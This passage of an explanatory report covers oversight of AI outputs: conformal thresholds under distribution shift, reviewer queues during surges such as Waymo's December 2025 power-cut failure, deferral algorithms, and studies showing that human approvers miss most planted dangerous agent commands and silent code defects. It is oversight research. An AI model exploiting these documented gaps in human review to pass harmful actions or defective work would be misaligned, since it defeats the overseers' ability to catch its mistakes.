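If the inputs have changed but the right answer to any given input has not, a firm can correct the threshold by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case x the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is above 1 for inputs that are more common now than before. Nobody knows these probabilities for text, but engineers can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it has seen equal numbers of each and thinks that a case is 80% likely to be new, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. This takes a batch of new inputs, but nobody has to label them.

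In the email example, the ordinary method gives each of the nine calibration scores a share of one tenth and reserves the last tenth for the new email. The shares add up to 80% at the eighth score, so the threshold is 0.65. The ninth score is 0.90. Suppose this month's emails look more like the three hardest ones, so those three get a weight of 2 and the other six get 0.5. The new email also gets 2, so the weights total 11. The shares now add up to 64% at 0.65 and 82% at 0.90, so the threshold moves to 0.90. The sets then include every department with a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.35, and more emails go to people.

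Unequal weights also make the calibration data less informative. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is 81/13.5 in this example, so nine emails provide about as much information as six. The share reserved for the new case grows with that case's own weight. If it exceeds the acceptable miss rate, no threshold is loose enough and the set for that case has to include every answer. With a miss rate of 10%, this is certain to happen when the effective sample size is below nine and the new case weighs at least as much as the heaviest old one. It is a practical problem. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, weighted conformal prediction declined to give a useful answer on up to 76% of points.

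Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to text. They compute the weights from embeddings of the questions and give the new question only as much weight as the heaviest old one, so the sets grow more slowly. They calibrated sixteen open models on one school or professional subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction and a coverage target of 90%, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage. It helped most where the shortfall had been largest, and the sets grew only modestly.

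The method doesn't restore the full guarantee, because coverage can still fall short if questions with similar embeddings get very different scores. The firm can't measure that shortfall without labels for the new questions. Coverage also depends on the quality of the weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) found that weights based on a classifier often only partly corrected the shortfall in tasks such as predicting toxicity. Weights chosen directly to make the old inputs match the new ones came closer to the target.

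Reweighting can't correct for a change in the right answers or in the scoring process. In Hu and Su's experiment, the questions were the same before and after, so every weight was 1 and the threshold didn't change.

### Correcting for a changed mix

When the new cases come from the same subgroups in different proportions, the correction is easier because the firm already has labelled examples of each. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that a new case belongs to subgroup k. The threshold is then the smallest q for which

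Σ λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where n_k is the number of calibration cases in subgroup k, m_k(q) is how many of them have scores of at most q, and ε is the acceptable miss rate.

A firm can compute λ for each email, so that a message clearly in Spanish gets the threshold for Spanish, or average λ over a whole batch, so that every email gets the same threshold. With 30% of emails in other languages, a batch threshold that covered 92% of English emails and 52% of the others would bring the average back to 80%, but people who don't write in English would still get much worse service. The batch version can use a less accurate classifier, because it only needs to get the proportion of each language right on average.

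Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs from 26 subgroups, mixed in 100 different proportions. Both met the 95% target in every mixture, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it in some. A cautious rule that applied the hardest subgroup's threshold to every photograph also met the target, but its sets were far larger than necessary.

Another version is for firms that don't know their subgroups. For each new case, it keeps only the most similar calibration cases and weights them by similarity. In a test closer to a review queue, this version set the threshold for flagging wrong answers from Llama 3 8B to trivia and maths questions. As the mix of the two changed, the capture rate stayed closer to its target than with a single fixed threshold. But all three methods need calibration data that include the kinds of case that arrive later, so none of them can correct for a subgroup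 missing from those data.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

Online adjustment doesn't require knowing what kind of change has happened. It applies the update from Overman and Bayati's system to the conformal threshold, loosening the threshold after each prediction set that misses the right answer and tightening it slightly after each set that contains the answer.

Suppose the acceptable miss rate is 10% and the real one suddenly rises to 30%. The threshold then moves by an average of 0.2η per labelled case, where η sets the step size. With η = 0.01, it takes at least 50 labelled cases to move by 0.1. A larger η would react faster but would also make the threshold fluctuate when nothing had changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* describes the minimum number of labels needed in practice as an open question.

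A firm normally learns the right answer only for the cases that people review, a problem known as selective feedback. If the system escalates cases whose prediction sets contain several answers and acts alone on those with one, the labels come from cases where the model was unsure. Nobody reviews a confident wrong answer, so it never counts as a miss and doesn't change the threshold. Adjusting the threshold online therefore requires labels from a random sample of the cases the system handled alone, as well as from the review queue.

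### How often tested rules broke their limits

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested several rules meant to keep the error rate among automated answers at or below 10%, using language models that choose from a list of options. The researchers calibrated the rules mainly on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science, then tested them in nine changed settings. These included messages to a bank, exam questions, a skewed mix of news topics, and lists with reworded options. Three training runs per setting gave each rule 27 tests.

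The conformal rule acted whenever the prediction set contained exactly one answer. The other rules used thresholds that had passed a statistical test on calibration cases. The learned score combined the highest probability with other signs of doubt, such as how close the second-best option was. SHIFT-JEV, the researchers' own system, added more signals and a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs. The last rule in this table applied the stricter threshold to every input.

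| Rule | Limit broken, 0.6B model | Automation rate | Limit broken, 4B model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| Stricter threshold for every input | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

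The conformal rule did badly partly because its guarantee covers only how often the sets miss the right answer, not this error rate. The thresholds that passed a test do have a guarantee for this error rate, but only with 90% confidence and only for cases like the calibration data. Two or three broken limits in 27 would be no surprise even without a shift, so the best rules came close to their guarantee. However, the tests share many questions, so differences of one or two broken limits are not meaningful.

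Using the stricter threshold everywhere lowered the larger model's automation rate from 60.1% to 52.7%. This protection would also add reviews on ordinary days. On cases like the calibration data, the rate fell from 92.9% to 85.3%, so the firm would review about 1,470 of its 10,000 daily outputs instead of 710. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only when they analysed their results afterwards, and they say it needs confirming.

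The results suggest that novelty alone is a poor trigger for review. Distance from familiar inputs had an AUROC of only 0.54 for predicting the smaller model's mistakes and 0.50, which is chance, for the larger one's. Adding distance to the learned score increased the number of violations across three error limits from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar. However, this was distance from the reference data, not from all of the models' training data.

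In some settings no threshold would have worked. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of answers it was most confident about. The safe rules could do little more than send every answer to people for review.

### Thresholds that carried over

A threshold can still work after some changes in the inputs. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a system that splits a long answer into claims and makes a claim vaguer if its confidence falls below a threshold, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a full date. The researchers used LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects, to choose thresholds that met a target for the share of claims that are wrong. They then applied those thresholds to FactScore, which asks for biographies.

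Averaged over five models, the share of wrong claims stayed broadly close to the target, especially when the target was low, but it was further off than on LongFact. The change in inputs was fairly mild, since both collections ask a model to recall facts and write them up at length. The system could also fall back on a vaguer claim, which is more forgiving than having to either release an answer or escalate it.

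*C-GRPO* (2026) tested a larger change in inputs. It calibrated a small model on grade-school maths, aiming for 88% set coverage, then tested it on increasingly different questions, up to very hard ones in science. Coverage stayed well above the lower limit implied by the total variation distance between the calibration and test questions. That is encouraging, but the limit can be far below 88% when the questions differ this much, so staying above it doesn't show that the threshold still met its target.

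Thresholds seem most likely to keep working when the model, the type of task and the difficulty stay roughly the same. A firm can check the model and the type of task itself, but it needs some labelled cases to check the difficulty.

### What a firm can detect without new labels

Unfamiliar inputs are easy to detect when there are many of them, even though unfamiliarity doesn't predict well which answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues kept a running total of how far each input's distance from familiar data exceeded the normal level, and raised an alarm when the total got too high. The alarm caught nearly every change to a new subject and nearly every stream in which many requests fitted none of the listed options, usually within about a dozen cases.

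It missed changes in the mix of right answers, because each input still looked ordinary. Confidence scores missed them too. The researchers caught them by counting how often the model chose each label, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For a window of recent cases, the test compares the observed count O of each label with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose that 50 emails normally include 20 about billing, 15 about delivery, 10 about returns and 5 about technical problems. After a sale, the model sorts 50 emails into 12, 11, 24 and 3. The total is 24.7, far above the value of 7.8 that chance alone exceeds one time in twenty. This table shows how often each method raised an alarm when every case came from the changed setting, with ranges across the two models:

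| Change | Distance from familiar inputs | Counts of the model's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New subject | 97–98% | 94–97% |
| Requests that fit no listed option | 98% | 94–98% |
| Different mix of right answers | 0% | 95–99% |
| Reordered, reworded or missing options | 0–1% | 64–70% |
| No change (false alarms) | 5–6% | 6–10% |

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not necessarily that the model is making more mistakes. In these tests, the skewed mix of news topics was no harder than the original data. An alarm also doesn't correct the threshold. When Saeed and colleagues switched to the stricter threshold after an alarm, the share of exam-question streams that exceeded the limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

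The firm can also detect a changed scoring process without labels by running a sample of the same inputs under the old and new conditions and comparing the answers. This shows how many answers changed, but not which version was right.

No method can use inputs and outputs alone to detect that the right answers have changed. When the firm moves refunds from billing to returns, customers send the same emails and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, so every label-free measure stays the same even though each refund email now goes to the wrong department. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* calls a shift that doesn't show in the inputs the most dangerous kind. On its air-quality data, coverage fell in the first weeks of use and stayed low.

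Only labelled cases can expose such a change, and random audits take time to do it. Suppose the firm audits 100 of its 9,600 unreviewed outputs a day and the error rate among them doubles from 2% to 4%. In a five-day week, the auditors would expect to find about 20 mistakes instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 mistakes would go off by chance in about one normal week in twenty and would catch the doubling about 85% of the time. By then, about 960 extra mistakes would have gone out. When the firm itself changes the rules, it can relabel its old cases under the new rules and recalibrate before the change takes effect, rather than wait for the audit.

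## What happens when there are too few reviewers

A threshold controls which cases go to people but not how many. Suppose the firm's threshold flags 5% of its 10,000 daily outputs, which gives its reviewers the 500 cases they can check each day. If a change in the inputs raises the flagged share to 15%, 1,500 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 1,000. After a five-day week, 5,000 cases are waiting. If reviewers take them in order of arrival, the newest will wait ten working days.

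The backlog also remains after the flagged share returns to 5%, because the team then has only enough time to review the new cases. Even if the share fell to 4%, leaving 100 spare reviews a day, clearing the 5,000 old cases would take 50 working days. This problem does not arise in the theorems on asking for help because the mentor in their model answers each question before the next input arrives.

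### Wait, drop, raise the threshold or stop

Suppose 150 of the day's 1,500 flagged outputs are wrong. If the firm lets the extra cases wait, none of those mistakes go out unread, but the delay gets longer every day. Waiting makes sense when the surge is short, the team has spare time afterwards and the outputs are still useful after a delay, unlike a reply to a customer whose flight leaves tonight.

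The firm could instead release whatever the reviewers don't reach. If they review flagged cases in order of arrival, they see an essentially random third of them, which contains about 50 of the 150 mistakes.

Raising the threshold until it flags only 500 cases makes better use of the same number of reviews than dropping flagged cases at random. If the score still ranks mistakes within the pile with an AUROC of 0.76, the top 500 contain about 102 mistakes under the normal-curve model, twice as many as a random 500 would. Random dropping is therefore hard to justify unless the shift has ruined the ranking. But the other 48 mistakes in the pile still go out unreviewed, probably when the model is least reliable.

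The last option is to stop the system. This prevents mistakes from going out, but it also holds back the 8,500 outputs that the trigger did not flag. A firm can limit the loss by stopping only the kind of work that caused the surge. This option is also suitable only where stopping is safe. Pausing refunds for a day annoys customers, but a driverless car that stops in an intersection can block an ambulance.

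### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The car stands still until it gets a reply.

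Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a timeline of the day. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or recall them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

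The cars managed most of the time. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The regulatory filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but this must be a count of stops, because there were only 829 cars.

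A small number of badly placed cars caused most of the harm. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. The queue for Waymo's first responder hotline also overflowed, so the city's dispatchers, who knew which cars were blocking emergencies, couldn't get through to the company that could move them. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

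Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so handling requests in order of arrival can waste scarce replies.

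### Why unfamiliar inputs arrive together

If each of the firm's 10,000 outputs had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the daily number of flags would nearly always be between 435 and 565. A team with a little spare time could cope with that. But unfamiliar inputs often have a common cause, such as a power cut, a new product or a change in the law, so hundreds can arrive at once. Waymo's practice of asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages but failed in a large one. Sending people the inputs least like the training data risks the same failure, because it is likely to produce the most cases on the days when the model most needs help.

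When many requests for help have the same cause, one answer can sometimes resolve them all. Hundreds of cars faced versions of the same question, and Waymo's main fix was to answer it once for the whole fleet. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the traffic lights are dark and reduces the number of requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in dark-signal requests, so that staff can act before the queue gets long, and a triage system to decide which problems to handle first. The company would not tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot easily judge how large a surge it could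 now handle.

The firm could do something similar by grouping its flagged cases by cause. If the 1,000 extra cases all concern one new product, a reviewer may be able to settle the question once and apply the answer to all of them. A wrong answer would then affect every case, so it would be wise to check a sample afterwards. Waymo's repair is also risky, because the cars now make more decisions alone in unusual conditions. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers had been correcting the cars' decisions rather than just confirming them.

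Waymo has since also stopped its service before a surge. In November 2026, it paused all service in San Francisco from 4 AM on a day when storms were approaching, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Its cars had caused some traffic backups during flooding the week before. The trouble in July had been worse. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that gridlock involving Waymo cars on Independence Day led the mayor to ask for statewide rules on robotaxis in major events and emergencies. Slow replies from remote staff may not have caused that gridlock.

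### A threshold that depends on the queue

A system can also adjust its threshold automatically as cases pile up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best way to do this for a language model that shares its work with a team of experts. In each round, a question may arrive and the model answers it with some level of confidence. The system either releases the answer or puts the question in the experts' queue, which has a maximum length. The cost of round t is

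c_hold × B_t + c_exp × A_t + c_e × (1 − A_t) × (1 − Y_t),

where B_t is the number of cases already waiting, A_t is 1 if the system escalates the new case and 0 if it doesn't, and Y_t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each waiting case costs c_hold per round, each review costs c_exp, and each wrong answer that goes out costs c_e. The experts are always right.

Let h be the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence. With b cases waiting, the best policy escalates when

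c_e × (1 − h) > M_t(b).

The left side is the expected cost of releasing the answer. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one case to the queue. The researchers prove that M_t(b) never falls as b rises. So a case that deserves a review when the queue is short may not deserve one when the queue is long.

The calculation is easy if no more cases are going to arrive. Suppose a mistake costs 100, a review costs 5 and waiting costs 1 per round, and the experts have a 0.5 chance of finishing a case in each round. A review then takes two rounds on average. A new case with b others ahead of it has to wait for b + 1 reviews, or 2(b + 1) rounds. The first of these rounds is free, because the cost counts only cases that were already waiting when the round began. Escalating therefore costs

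5 + 2(b + 1) − 1 = 6 + 2b.

If the model is 80% accurate on cases like this one, the average penalty for releasing its answer is 100 × 0.2 = 20. With six cases waiting, the penalty for escalating is 18, so the system should escalate. With seven waiting, both penalties are 20, and the policy is to release the answer in a tie.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of escalating one more | Escalate if the model's accuracy is below |
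| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 94% |
| 3 | 12 | 88% |
| 6 | 18 | 82% |
| 7 | 20 | 80% |
| 20 | 46 | 54% |

If waiting did no harm, the cut-off would be 95% at any queue length, as in the simple cost rule. If more cases are coming, the new one may also take up reviewing time needed for them. The cost of escalating is then at least as high as in the table, and the system may have to start releasing these answers when the queue is shorter.

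The hard part in practice is estimating how much harm waiting causes. In the model, every waiting case adds the same penalty in every round. For Waymo, the harm from one more waiting car probably rose during the evening as the streets filled up, and a car in front of a fire engine did far more harm than one at an empty corner.

### Learning only from the cases people see

The rule depends on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, which the system has to estimate as it runs. As with online adjustment of a threshold, the system gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. Here the feedback is also delayed until the case reaches the front of the queue. Escalating more cases to improve the estimate makes the queue longer.

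Selective feedback makes some errors permanent. Suppose the model is 60% accurate at some level of confidence, but its first three reviewed answers at that level are all right, which has a 22% chance of happening. A system that uses the average so far would put the accuracy at 100% and stop escalating those cases, so it would never get the feedback that could correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low does much less damage, because the system keeps escalating and the reviews soon raise the estimate.

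The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore assumes the worst accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If n reviewed answers at some level had an average accuracy of ĥ, it uses the lowest q for which

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds and

kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log[(1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)].

This quantity is zero when q equals ĥ and grows as they move apart. For T = 100,000, the right side of the inequality is about 14. When every reviewed answer was right, the formula simplifies to q = exp(−14/n). After ten right answers out of ten, the algorithm uses an accuracy of only 25%, and after 100 out of 100 it uses 87%. So it escalates many cases at first and fewer as the evidence builds up. Because it puts these estimates into the queue-dependent rule, it also escalates fewer cases when many are waiting.

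The researchers measure regret, which here is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the accuracies from the start and faces the same queue. With K levels of confidence and T cases, the worst-case regret grows roughly as √(KT), so a hundred times as many cases lead to about ten times as much regret, or about a tenth as much per case. If every accuracy is either exactly at a threshold or at least γ away from it, the regret grows only as K log T / γ. It depends on γ because telling an accuracy from a threshold takes a number of reviews proportional to 1/γ², and each wrong decision in the meantime adds a loss proportional to γ. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

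They tested the algorithm on small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the measure of confidence. A wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, and the queue could hold eight. This table gives the regret after 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B:

| Rule | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Medical exam questions |
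| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with a less cautious bound | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses the average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treats agreement as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns, but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, so the rule that trusted agreement did very badly. On the harder maths, agreement was a better guide, and that rule beat KL-PBD but didn't beat its less cautious version. The largest losses came from ignoring the queue. When the researchers slowed the experts to a 20% chance of finishing a case each round on the medical questions, two rules that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds. A full queue can't accept new cases, so these rules in effect dropped cases based on when they arrived, not how badly they needed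 review. When experts finished every case immediately, considering the queue made no difference.

Managing the queue well doesn't make up for a shortage of experts. In a simulation with a model that was right 68% of the time, KL-PBD raised the accuracy of the final answers to 77% when experts finished a case in one round out of five, 89% when they finished one in half the rounds, and 99% when they finished one in every round.

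The regret bounds also assume that each question is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, which would not hold in the San Francisco outage. In a power cut, the rule would still escalate less as the queue grew, but it would be using accuracies learned on ordinary days.

### Content moderation with changing loads

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) allows both the flow of cases and the number of reviewers to change over time. Its example is a social network deciding which posts to remove. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms commonly send reviewers the posts whose estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the reviewers fall behind, and when few arrive, they have time to review other posts but aren't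 sent any.

Reviewing a post that is probably good can be more useful than reviewing a borderline one, if the first could do much more harm. Suppose that half the posts of one kind do one unit of harm a day and half do one unit of good. The average is zero, so these posts are as borderline as possible. Keeping them all allows an average of 0.5 units of harm per post each day, and removing them all loses 0.5 units of good. Suppose that 30% of the posts of another kind do ten units of harm a day and 70% do ten units of good. The average is clearly good, so a platform with fixed thresholds might keep them all without review. But that allows an average of 3 units of harm per post each day, so reviewing one of these posts avoids six times as much loss on average.

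Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, multiplies this daily loss by the number of days the post will be on view. It sends the post to a reviewer if the result, times a chosen weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1 and ten days on view, the rule would send a post of the first kind only if fewer than five were waiting, and one of the second kind only if fewer than 30 were. Reviewers then work on the kind with the most posts waiting, after an adjustment for how long each kind takes to review. The rule needs no forecast of the load, because the length of the queue shows when there are too many cases.

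BACID's average regret grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays up, while the regret of relying only on the model or only on people grows in proportion to that time. If posts stay up four times as long, the bound for BACID doubles. As in the question-answering model, the reviewers never make mistakes.

In the question-answering model, the language model's answers are fixed, and the system learns from reviews only when to trust them. In content moderation, the platform also learns from reviews whether to keep or remove a kind of post. A kind may do so little harm that no single post seems worth a review, yet the platform may still be making the wrong choice about all of them. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate queue for posts that are worth reviewing mainly for their labels. The queue holds one post at a time and reviewers take that post first, so it uses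 little of their time even in a surge. They argue that setting aside a fixed part of the team for labelling is worse, because it can't adapt to the load and may waste reviews.

An overloaded firm has a similar reason to keep some of its random audits, because its trigger is most likely to be out of date during a surge.

### How much review a reliability target needs

A firm can avoid some overload by working out in advance how many reviews its system needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. A typical audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a person would review the verdicts below a threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

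R = (share accepted × accuracy of those) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers).

The researchers assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that R was at least 76%. The last column of this table applies the results to a firm with 10,000 such audits a day:

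| System | Accuracy without review | Share of cases reviewed | Reviews a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 2,130 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 2,240 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 2,960 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 3,920 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 6,770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 10,000 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. The extra 960 reviews a day are nearly twice what a team of twelve can do. GPT-5.4's stated confidence was also worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.601 compared with 0.681 for Sonnet 5. A firm that compared the two on accuracy alone would not foresee the extra reviews.

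Some of the differences come from the limited choice of thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the researchers' requirements sent every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its mistakes better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed 61.9% of cases reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because the nearest threshold it could use overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues warn against comparing systems at a single target for this reason.

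GPT-5.5 was 75.7% accurate, but people had to review a fifth of its cases to reach the 76% target. Much of that review was needed to be confident of meeting the target. The researchers aimed five points above it to allow for luck in choosing a threshold, and GPT-5.5's estimated reliability was 84.3%. GLM-5.2 was also 75.7% accurate, but it had too little room for error. With only 10.9% of cases going to people, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower confidence limit was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify.

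Automation quickly loses its benefit as the accuracy target rises. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's cases. No threshold could raise any system's accuracy above 90%, because the reviewers were right only 90% of the time. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, three of the 15 systems that qualified at the 76% target would no longer qualify with the same thresholds.

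## How well people check what they are sent

In two 2026 experiments, people missed most of the mistakes planted in the work of AI coding agents. Yet most of the theory about sending cases to people assumes that the person gets them right.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic tested Claude Code's approval prompts on 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

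| | Person rejected it | Person approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most to a firm that has software check everything first. People caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that people were worst at catching what the software missed. Having people check everything the classifier allowed would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

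Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure everywhere. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers weren't risking their own files, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Answering a yes-or-no prompt in the middle of other work also differs from spending ten minutes on one output. The study is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval prompts, but weaker evidence about the firm's 500 reviews.

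In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission and 39% of the plans it proposes. These figures don't measure how often people catch problems, since most commands are safe and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else. But the gap suggests that people engage more with one large decision than with a long series of small ones.

In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The design of the approval prompts is part of the reason. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

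*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge what the command would do.

### Mistakes in work that looks finished

People do better when they review finished work, but still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automated checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

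Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. The improvement may be due to that feedback or to practice.

Their confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught, and one rated themselves less thorough. A firm that wants reviewers to flag their own weak reviews should therefore ask how thoroughly they checked.

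Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. It is still worrying for the firm, whose reviewers would usually see correct outputs between defects. Four of the six tasks in the experiment contained a defect, but only about one in seven of the firm's reviewed outputs would, even with a trigger that has an AUROC of 0.76.

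At the two rates that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, reviewers would catch 20 or 37 of the 72 mistakes that this trigger sends them. To catch 37 at the lower rate, the firm would need a trigger that sent reviewers about 130 mistakes.

Interviews help explain why reviewers miss such defects. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. When they reviewed its work afterwards, many assumed that the code followed the plan they had approved, treated passing tests as proof that it was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. All three shortcuts would miss a silent defect like those in the experiment. One developer did read every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Dhanorkar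 and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to the amount of code that agents produce.

Reviewers also did less with each change at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Yet as output doubled, developers didn't revert a larger share of changes, and they weren't especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

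This is the best evidence that a firm can reduce human review without obvious harm. Perhaps the missing comments would rarely have caught serious mistakes, or automated reviewers caught those mistakes instead, since the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Attention as a limited supply

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can mean that they catch fewer mistakes. Turan explores this with a simulated reviewer who catches a dangerous action with probability

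r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

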